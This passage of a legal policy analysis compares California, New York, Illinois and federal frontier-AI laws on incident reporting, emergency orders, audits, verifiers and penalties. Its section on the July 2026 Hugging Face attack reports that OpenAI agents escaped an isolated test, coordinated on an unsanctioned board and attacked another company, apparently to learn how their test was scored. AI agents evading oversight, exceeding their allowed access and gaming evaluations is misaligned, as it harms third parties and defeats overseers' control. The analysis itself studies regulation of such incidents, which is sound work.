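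SB 53's rule on changes may not have applied to this revision, because Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can keep its most ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy and put only less ambitious ones in the framework that a court can enforce. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both documents, so Anthropic could not drop its pledge to pause and still tell the public that it would.

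If the pledge had been in the legal framework, Anthropic would have had until 26 March to publish the new text and a justification. It would not have needed approval or had to show that the new policy was as safe as the old one. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitors have made no such pledge" would probably have been enough. The law would have penalized a company that left the pledge in its framework and kept building without adequate safeguards. In effect, it encourages companies to withdraw promises openly when they no longer intend to keep them.

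Supporters of disclosure can answer that it is useful for companies to withdraw commitments openly, because lawmakers can see which ones companies drop, when, and the reasons they give, and then decide which to make compulsory. The legislature expresses much the same idea in its SB 53 findings, which refer to building an "evidence environment". On this view, weak frameworks are also useful, because they show lawmakers what companies won't do voluntarily.

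Events in 2026 give this reply only modest support, though California did move toward tougher rules. On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked the state to go beyond reporting and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, as well as stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). By the end of September Governor Newsom had signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems, according to CBS News. But OpenAI made its request a month after its models had attacked another company, and it had learned of the attack from the victim, so the tougher rules look more like a response to an accident than to disclosure.

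OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra duties would cost smaller developers more than they could easily absorb and could protect OpenAI from competition. He added that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often can't.

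The reply also depends on the promises being specific. If five companies each say they test for dangerous abilities "where appropriate", a legislator who reads all five frameworks learns very little about what any of them does. Publication creates useful evidence only when companies have to be specific, which SB 53 doesn't require.

### A federal minimum

New York and Illinois don't solve this problem directly. Both keep California's basic design, so a developer can probably use much the same documents in all three states. New York also requires developers to register with the state. Illinois requires a yearly audit, which can reveal that a company broke its promises but can't make those promises stronger.

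The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to review the requirements every year.

| Rule | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework content | Ten topics; the developer decides what to promise | Nine topics; the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements |
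| When a changed model needs a new report | The developer explains its own test | The Under Secretary sets the criteria |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer picks | Every three months, or on a schedule the Under Secretary agrees to |
| Redacted material | The developer keeps the full text for five years | Same, and the developer sends the government an unredacted copy |
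| False statements | Any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Knowingly false or misleading statements in transparency reports |

If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, the minimum requirements would be due within 180 days, by 28 August 2027, and companies that were already large would have to publish their frameworks by 1 March 2028. The first deadline would be tight because the Under Secretary would have to propose the requirements and take public comments first. Companies would have to publish even if the requirements were late. In that case, they would write their first frameworks much as they do in California.

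It is unclear how strict the minimum could be, but the Under Secretary could surely require every framework to name the tests a company uses and the results that trigger extra safeguards. That requirement alone would have narrowed the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because OpenAI would have had to state in advance which safeguards applied at each level and how it measured autonomy.

A rule that forbade releasing a model above a certain test score would be much more contentious, because it would turn a disclosure duty into a safety standard. The bill mostly requires "information relating to how" a developer does things, so a company could plausibly argue that Congress had authorized only rules about the document. An Under Secretary who opposed regulation could instead set requirements that every company already met.

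California's list of topics includes how a company applies safeguards after an assessment finds danger. The federal list also omits this topic, although two later items refer to "such mitigation" as if it were there. The drafters seem to have split California's topic on thresholds in two and accidentally dropped the one on safeguards.

They also left out California's tenth topic, risk from internal use, which includes models that get around a company's oversight. The bill does cover how a developer decides whether to use a model internally, and it keeps the confidential summaries. Still, the omission is odd after an attack that began inside a company's own testing environment. The Under Secretary could restore both topics by regulation, since the nine are only the minimum the rules must address.

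The redaction rule is better than SB 53's in one way and worse in another. The government would automatically get the full text, but companies could also redact material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". Because a framework largely describes such mechanisms, a broad reading of the phrase could let a developer black out most of the public version. The Under Secretary may issue standards for how companies justify redactions, and they would be needed most for redactions made on this ground.

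The bill also lets a developer delay publishing a transparency report if it releases a model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. The developer can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it once the model is released more widely. That is sensible for a model that a defense agency tests in secret, as long as the government reads the report.

The FRONTIER Act falls furthest short of SB 53 on false statements. If Alder's chief executive said in a television interview that biologists test every model, knowing that they had stopped, the company would violate SB 53. It would not violate the FRONTIER Act's ban, which covers only transparency reports and so excludes even the framework itself. For a transparency report, the government would still have to prove that the company knew the statement was wrong, which usually takes internal emails or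 a witness.

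## Incident reports and emergency orders

Frameworks and model reports describe how a developer plans to avoid a disaster, while incident reports cover what goes wrong anyway. The three state laws and both House texts require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, but they differ on the deadline and on whether an incident must injure someone before developers have to report it.

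### Where SB 53 waits for an injury

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of incident:

- someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
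- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count).

The FRONTIER Act lists the same incidents as SB 53 but doesn't require an injury before stolen weights or a loss of control must be reported. If a foreign intelligence service copied Alder's weights, the federal bill would require a report within days of Alder finding out, whereas SB 53 would require one only after the theft had led to an injury. That injury might happen a year later in another country, and Alder might never learn that it was connected to the theft.

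The injury condition also weakens SB 53's emergency rule. A developer has 24 hours to warn an appropriate authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But a loss of control isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. If one of Alder's models escaped into a hospital network and was about to change patients' drug doses, the 24-hour rule would usually apply only after a patient had been harmed. It would apply earlier only if the model had also deceived Alder.

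The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the harm requirement among the changes that Senator Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns. Developers have a fair complaint about the broader version. The FRONTIER Act makes no exception for trivial cases, so an engineer who opens a weights file without permission has gained unauthorized access. Neither text defines "loss of control", so it is unclear whether an agent that keeps running for a minute after an order to stop would count. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer and could miss a serious one among many minor ones. Congress could exclude brief or harmless lapses, which would be much safer than waiting for an injury before requiring a report.

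According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft also required no actual harm, but it left out deception. The group describes all three state laws as requiring harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's law covers deception in nearly the same words as California's.

### Who receives the report, and when

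| Text | Recipient | Ordinary deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, once the developer reasonably believes an incident occurred |
| SB 315 | The state of Illinois | 72 hours |
| Great American AI Act | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office | 15 days after discovery |
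| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief |

The New York row is based on the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, which presents the shorter deadline as an improvement on California's. The Illinois and June draft deadlines come from the Future of Privacy Forum. Like California, New York and both House texts require a warning within 24 hours when there is imminent danger to life. Under the FRONTIER Act, that warning goes to a law enforcement agency.

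The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as the period's length. If Birch's security team found strong signs on 1 March that someone had copied its weights, and investigators confirmed it on 15 March, the FRONTIER Act would require a report by 4 March. Under a rule like the June draft's, Birch could argue that it discovered the theft only on 15 March and had until 30 March to report it. An early report will contain mistakes, but California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all let a developer amend it.

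The reports are short. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. California requires the same information. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more by regulation.

In California, members of the public can also report incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the state is required to review only the reports from developers. All frontier developers must report incidents, though under SB 53 only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so.

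California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. From 1 January 2027, the office must report anonymized, combined information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, a description of one large incident in 2026 would identify the developer unless it were too vague to tell legislators much.

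The FRONTIER Act would also keep incident reports confidential and limit access to officials who need the information, although state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The Under Secretary would give Congress and the president an anonymized summary each year from 2028. The bill expressly exempts verifiers' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, but, possibly by accident, it has no matching exemption for incident reports. The government would probably have to rely on that law's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, to withhold them.

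SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow those instead. A developer that makes this choice and breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53. Companies could therefore avoid duplicate reports without Congress preempting state law.

### The Hugging Face attack

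The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these definitions because it was serious and apparently injured nobody. OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately. In "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), it found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

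The answers in this table are legal inferences, and no court is known to have ruled on them. They assume that the agents ran on models above the computation threshold and that OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July.

| Text | Status in July 2026 | Would OpenAI have owed a report? | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in effect | No; once in effect, probably the same question as in California | 23 July, if it had applied |
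| SB 315 | Signed that month | Probably the same question, if it had applied | 23 July, if it had applied |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if enacted | 4 August |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | Yes, if enacted | 23 July |

OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked another company, which is a loss of control on any ordinary reading. The FRONTIER Act would therefore have required OpenAI to tell the Under Secretary by 23 July. The June draft would have given OpenAI until 4 August to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

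SB 53 is much harder to apply. The loss of control doesn't count without an injury. Treating the incident as a catastrophic risk that had materialized would probably require more than $1 billion in damage, which seems unlikely for a two-and-a-half-day break-in at one company. Hugging Face stores other developers' models, but access to their weights would not have triggered OpenAI's duty to report, because a developer must report only incidents that pertain to its own frontier models.

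The remaining ground for requiring a report is deception. The attorney general could argue that the agents got around OpenAI's monitoring by communicating on a board it hadn't approved, when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI could answer that escaping a test environment isn't the same as deceiving the people who run it. The exception for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because this test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to elicit deception. The cooperation of hundreds of agents in a real attack is also good evidence of increased catastrophic risk. California has a respectable argument, but a law about dangerous AI should clearly require a report of this attack.

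Even once in effect, New York's law might not cover an experimental model running entirely outside the state, because the model might have no link to New York. The 24-hour rules would probably not have applied anywhere, since the attack targeted a software platform and posed no obvious threat to life.

Hugging Face had no duty to report under any of these definitions, even though it disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. This exposes a weakness in all the texts. A developer that monitors its models badly discovers incidents late, so its deadline is later too. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" test helps a little, because a company that already has the key facts can't wait for certainty, but it doesn't cover facts the company failed to learn. A duty to report what the developer knew or should have known would be stricter and would give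 companies a reason to watch their models more closely.

### The power to stop a model

Filing an incident report doesn't by itself restrict a model, and SB 53 has no clause that lets California suspend or restrict one. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce that power when a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so the Secretary could restrict an experimental model that is still being tested. It would apply to frontier developers of every size, including Cedar.

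An order can restrict a model without shutting it down. For example, the Secretary could let Alder keep using its model without an internet connection, or suspend access only for certain customers until Alder installed a safeguard.

In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill, every final order has to begin as a provisional one. If the Secretary served a provisional order on Alder on 1 June, the process would run like this:

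1. Before serving it, the Secretary gives Alder notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the risk is too imminent. The order itself needs only a preliminary determination.
2. Alder has until 11 June to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
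3. The provisional order lapses on 16 July, 45 days after service, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. To keep the restriction, the Secretary issues a final order before then, with a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. A final order issued on 15 July lasts 90 days, until 13 October.
5. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

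The Secretary must lift the order early if Alder meets the conditions stated in the order or the danger passes. If Alder asks the Secretary to lift the order, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

Alder could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The court could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Filing the case wouldn't suspend the order.

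A violation carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day it continues. That is less than a fifth of daily revenue for a company like Alder, which takes in about $55 million a day. The criminal penalties are a stronger deterrent. Anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, risks up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Once the government shows a violation, a court must also order compliance, without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

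The order would normally extend to fine-tuned copies of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, which would prevent Alder from evading a suspension by distilling the model into a new one. But the order binds only Alder, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. If Alder had already published the weights, the order would not bind most people who have copies, so for open-weight models the power is useful mainly before release.

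### Speed and the risk of abuse

The best argument for section 8 is speed. A lawsuit can take months to prepare, which is too slow to stop an attack in progress. The developer may act sooner, but it has a commercial reason to decide that its model is safe enough to keep running. The bill also requires licensed verifiers to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to the Secretary within 72 hours, and a referral would be of little use if the Secretary couldn't act on it.

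However, the legal test is much looser than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Under a literal reading, a model could qualify because a material risk exists today, even if any disaster is years away. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could settle the matter by requiring a substantial likelihood of catastrophe within a stated period.

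The Secretary, a political appointee who serves at the president's pleasure, would issue the provisional order, choose the hearing officer and decide whether the evidence was adequate. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary also appoints, but doesn't need that official's agreement. An administration could therefore punish a developer for public criticism by suspending its main product for up to 45 days before a court could review the evidence.

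The only constitutional claims the bill preserves during those 45 days are claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A developer that accused the Secretary of retaliating against its speech would instead be challenging one misuse of a possibly valid law. A judge might still hear the case, because courts are reluctant to read a statute as closing off constitutional claims entirely, but the wording gives the government a good argument for delay.

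The public might not know about the order. The Secretary must send it to four congressional committees within three days, but has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The requirement for a technical assessment is also weak. It applies to a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, so the Secretary can avoid preparing an assessment by not publishing any methods.

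Congress could fix these problems without giving up a fast response. It could keep the immediate provisional order but let a judge review it within a week, use a hearing officer from outside the Commerce Department, and require the Secretary to publish assessment methods before the power takes effect. Most emergencies can be contained within a week, and review that soon would make a vindictive order less attractive.

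### The only federal route

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it the same way. Other federal laws could not authorize such a restriction unless they expressly referred to section 8, and a developer could sue to block any official who tried.

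The clause is justified because it makes the protections in section 8 harder to bypass. Without it, a president who found the hearings and time limits inconvenient could avoid them by using another emergency power.

It could also slow the response to an emergency. If a model escaped and began attacking military networks, the Defense Department might want to order its developer to shut it down at once. If the reason was an imminent catastrophic risk, the department would have to go through the Secretary of Commerce. That might take an hour if the two departments cooperated, and much longer if they disagreed about the evidence. The president might also claim independent constitutional authority to defend the country, which Congress can't remove by statute.

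Officials would keep their existing powers to deal with smaller dangers. An agency could use an existing safety law to restrict a model that threatened 20 people, but if the same model threatened 2,000 and the agency acted for that reason, it would need section 8. This gives agencies an incentive to describe a catastrophic danger as something else, such as a consumer protection problem. The developer would then sue, and the model would keep running while a court decided whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the agency's real reason. An exception for immediate military and law enforcement action, with a deadline of a few days for the Secretary to take over, would avoid much of that delay.

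## Audits, licensed verifiers and penalties

The Secretary's emergency power applies to a model that is already dangerous. An outside reviewer can find a problem earlier, while the developer still has time to fix it. The reviewer can check whether the developer followed its own framework (a compliance audit) or judge whether the framework is good enough (an adequacy assessment).

A compliance audit should catch Alder if it promises to have biologists test every new model and then skips the test. But if Alder promises to use outside testers "where appropriate" and never judges it appropriate, it could pass a compliance audit every year, and only an adequacy assessment would expose the problem.

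| Text | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | None |
| RAISE Act | None | None |
| SB 315 | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | None |
| Great American AI Act | Large developers, every six months | Large developers, every six months |
| FRONTIER Act | Large and very large developers, yearly | Very large developers, at least every six months |

Under the June draft, licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have done both jobs, and the requirement would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

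The July bill assigns auditing and verification to separate parties and has no expiry date. Alder would need both an auditor and a verifier, Birch only an auditor, and Cedar neither. In Illinois, only Alder is large enough to need an audit.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, would require a verifier for any developer that passes either the revenue threshold or the spending threshold. That goes too far, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and one frontier model would need a verifier.

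### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois lawmakers delayed their law's main duties from 2027 to 2028. They also clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer and the audit firm may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules apply to the firm. If one of its employees owned shares in the developer, the audit report would have to disclose the conflict, but the law doesn't expressly bar that employee from the audit.

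The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. The company may forbid note-taking and make the auditor work on its premises. The final report describes whether the company "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

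If an auditor found that the company had skipped a promised test, the attorney general would have a reason to investigate, which SB 53 doesn't provide.

The FRONTIER Act's audit clause repeats most of the Illinois wording, but the audit is narrower. An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks and disclosure, which also covers model reports, summaries on internal use and false statements. The federal auditor would check only compliance with the framework. If Alder published a model report two weeks late, the Illinois auditor would have to consider the delay, but the federal auditor could ignore it unless the framework included a commitment to publish reports on time.

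Both texts require a developer to have a framework and hire an auditor from the same date, so the first auditor may be examining a framework only a few days old. Neither text sets a deadline for finishing the audit, so a developer that hired its auditor on time could let the work continue for a year without clearly breaking the law.

Compliance audits give companies another reason to promise little. An adequacy assessment discourages this, because a competent assessor should fail a framework that commits the company to nothing. The FRONTIER Act would apply that pressure only to very large developers. For Birch, the government's minimum requirements for frameworks would have to prevent weak commitments.

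### From licence to referral

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act sets out most of the verifier's work in sections 3 and 5. If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, the process for Alder could run like this:

1. By 28 August 2027, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security issues the licensing rules.
2. A would-be verifier applies with a plan that covers its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it will keep up with new technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
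3. The Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client on, say, 1 December 2027. Alder then has until 1 December 2028 to hire a licensed verifier of its choice.
4. Alder gives the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It may impose security rules, but these must be narrowly tailored, and the verifier must report any material limits on its access.
5. The verifier sends each assessment to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time. If one arrives on 1 June 2029, Alder must tell the verifier by 15 June what it has done, or will do, about any recommended fixes.
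6. The verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. By 1 July, Alder sends the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

The verifier also covers models that Alder uses only internally. If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the verifier has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. If the verifier decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

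The Under Secretary has a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence, which is a serious gap. If no applicant ever qualified, or an Under Secretary who disliked the system rejected them all, Alder would never have to hire a verifier. Congress could set a date after which very large developers would have to get an interim assessment from an unlicensed auditor.

The bill also doesn't directly require a developer to make the recommended fixes. Alder could reply that it disagreed with the verifier and would change nothing. The verifier would call the response inadequate and Alder would publish a redacted report of the dispute, but Alder would not have broken any rule as the bill is written. The Under Secretary must issue rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action" and could try to use them to require fixes. A developer would probably challenge such a rule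 in court, so Congress should state clearly whether fixes are compulsory.

A verifier would face harsher penalties than a developer. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan were misleading, its independence were compromised, its methods became obsolete or it broke its duties under the bill. The verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame.

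That defense would encourage verifiers to report problems. But it wouldn't protect a verifier that made an honest mistake, because its assessment would be partly to blame. A verifier that discovered in March that its January assessment was wrong would have to report this within a week and could lose its licence for the error. Some verifiers would be tempted not to recheck their old work carefully. A rule that protected verifiers who promptly corrected honest mistakes would remove that temptation.

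### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The verifier must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The term was already in the June draft, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls it the benchmark for verifiers' assessments.

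Applying the definition reveals a problem that isn't obvious from its wording. Suppose Alder's new model would produce $40 billion in benefits over a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause is an engineered pandemic that kills 100,000 people. Federal agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death when they weigh new rules. At a round figure of $10 million per death, the pandemic would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of the pandemic that year is below 4%, because 4% of $1 trillion is $40 billion.

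Very few people would accept a 4% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths from one company's product. The answer also changes dramatically with the estimate of benefits:

| Estimated benefits in one year | Highest chance of the pandemic that would pass |
|---|---|
| $100 billion, if Alder's forecasts are optimistic | 10% |
| $40 billion | 4% |
| $2 billion, if rival models already offer the rest | 0.2% |

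The bill doesn't assign anyone to estimate the benefits. The verifier would presumably have to do it, because an applicant's plan has to include its metrics and methods. The verifier would need sales forecasts and customer data, mostly from Alder, which has an incentive to be optimistic. The bill also doesn't say whether to count benefits people could get from an existing model. In this example, that choice alone changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 20.

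The probabilities are even harder to estimate. One verifier might put the chance of the pandemic at 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $1 billion, and pass the model. Another might put it at 1 in 10, for an expected loss of $100 billion, and fail it. There is no record of past AI-caused pandemics to check these estimates against, and Alder chooses which verifier to hire.

The benchmark would also let a company skip cheap precautions. Suppose the chance of the pandemic is 2%, so the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes. A $50 million safeguard would cut the chance to 1% and save $10 billion in expected losses. Any sensible regulator would require it, but the benchmark doesn't, because the benefits already outweigh the risk.

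Supporters could fairly answer that every safety regulator weighs benefits against risks. The Food and Drug Administration approves medicines that kill some patients, because they save many more. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model. But the FDA has clinical trials that measure both benefits and risks, and the patients who take the risk usually also get the benefit, while most victims of a pandemic would get little from Alder's model.

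The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, so the Under Secretary could improve the benchmark by regulation. The requirements could set a common value for each death, exclude benefits that existing models already provide, and make verifiers publish a range of probabilities instead of one number. Requiring cheap safeguards would go beyond the bill's definition, so it probably needs an amendment. Congress could add that a model passes only if the developer has also taken every precaution that costs much less than the harm it would prevent.

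### Is it too early for audits?

The simplest argument for delaying mandatory audits is that there are too few qualified auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called AI auditing a "nascent industry" to explain why SB 53's audit requirement, which was later cut, would not start until 2030. Illinois chose 2028, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says gives auditors roughly a year and a half to build expertise.

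But waiting doesn't create auditors by itself, because a firm has little reason to hire 50 specialists in frontier safety if no developer has to buy an audit. A fixed future date gives investors and job applicants a reason to prepare. Illinois's decision to set one is therefore better than California's decision to drop the audit requirement.

States have also considered ways to build a market for AI auditors and verifiers. DLA Piper reports that Virginia directed officials to study whether licensed verifiers are feasible. In California, the 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with the state, and the 2025 version of SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models.

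A better objection is that the methods are immature, though this applies mainly to adequacy assessments. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and an outside assessor would have had the same trouble. A compliance auditor mostly needs records and interviews. King compares the auditor to a professor who glances at an essay to check that the student answered the question, which is much easier than judging the argument. The comparison works when a framework's promises are precise, but an auditor can't check a promise of "adequate testing" without deciding what is adequate.

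King's main argument for licensed verifiers is that private organizations will improve the methods faster. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) made a similar argument for the June draft, calling private organizations "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The argument is plausible for testing methods, which would soon be out of date if Congress wrote them into a statute.

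Competition among verifiers is less reassuring when developers choose their own. King expects developers to avoid verifiers known for slow or incompetent work, and they probably would, but they would also avoid verifiers known for giving clients failing results. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis because the banks that sold mortgage securities paid for the ratings. Many top-rated securities collapsed.

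The threat of losing a licence keeps verifiers in check only if someone discovers when they are too lenient. The Under Secretary could find out by ordering another verifier to repeat an assessment. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. Even so, it would be safer to have the Under Secretary assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a common fund that developers finance. Verifiers could still compete for licences, but they would have no reason to please a particular client.

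The bill expressly bans contingent fees for compliance auditors but not for verifiers, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to the Under Secretary's rules. This is backwards, because verifiers have far more room for judgment and so more opportunity to favor a client.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that backs the bill, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill's immunity clause makes that difficult. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over losses from a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. If a verifier took a bribe to pass a model that then did $5 billion of property damage without hurting anyone, the owners could not recover anything from the verifier, although prosecutors could still charge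 it with bribery.

Some liability protection for verifiers makes sense, because a small firm could not insure itself against a claim for billions of dollars and might never enter the market. Capping damages and requiring verifiers to carry insurance would keep them in business while still making careless work expensive.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to clarify some of its auditing provisions. AVERI's statement appears in *What They're Saying*, a July 2026 collection by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

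AVERI's statement doesn't specify which ones, but the redaction rules are a good candidate. Under one clause, the Under Secretary can request a compliance audit but receives only the redacted version. Another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which would include that audit. The government should get the full report, since the redactions may hide the most important finding.

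Compliance audits of precise promises should start now, despite these objections. Adequacy assessments should start too, because people learn to do them through practice, but for the first few years their conclusions will be educated guesses. Officials should treat a passing result as weak evidence that a model is safe.

### What a violation would cost

All three state laws use civil penalties, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Illinois follows New York's scale of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's maximum is also $1 million per violation, but each day a violation continues counts as a new one.

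Suppose each of the three invented companies sent in an incident report 30 days late, and had never broken the law before.

| Company | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $1 million | $30 million |
| Birch | None | $30 million |
| Cedar | None | $30 million |

The copy of SB 53 in AGORA penalizes only large frontier developers and doesn't increase the maximum penalty for each day a violation continues. Once Alder has missed the deadline, waiting another month to report doesn't raise that maximum, although the court must consider how severe the violation is. Under the FRONTIER Act, each extra day could cost Alder another $1 million, which gives it a reason to report even after missing the deadline.

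Even $30 million is a small amount for Alder, which takes in that much in about 13 hours. Birch would need about 55 days and Cedar three years. The bill sets only a maximum, so a court could order much less. Still, a penalty tied to a company's size would deter large developers more without threatening small ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's SB 1047 capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $400 million of computing, the limits would have been $40 million and $120 million.

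The daily multiplier is easy to apply to a missing document but not to a single act. If Alder released a model without a promised test and ran the test 30 days later, the government would argue that the violation lasted 30 days, which would make the maximum penalty $30 million. Alder would argue that it released the model only once, which would make the maximum $1 million. The bill should therefore define when a violation ends.

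The U.S. attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction ordering Alder to publish the missing report or let the auditor in, a remedy that SB 53 lacks for these duties. The order may matter more than the penalty to a company that can easily afford to pay.

The bill's list of penalties appears to contain a mistake. It penalizes a very large developer for violating subsection 5(k), which only lets state officials sign up for reports and gives developers nothing to violate. The drafters may have meant to include the next subsection, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years but has no penalty. As written, a developer that shredded those records could face an injunction, which wouldn't restore them, but no penalty under section 5.

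People harmed by a model could not use these laws to sue its developer for damages. Illinois and New York rule out private lawsuits, while California lets only its attorney general seek penalties but doesn't ban private lawsuits as explicitly, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The FRONTIER Act doesn't create a private right to sue developers either. An injured person would have to sue under other law, such as negligence.

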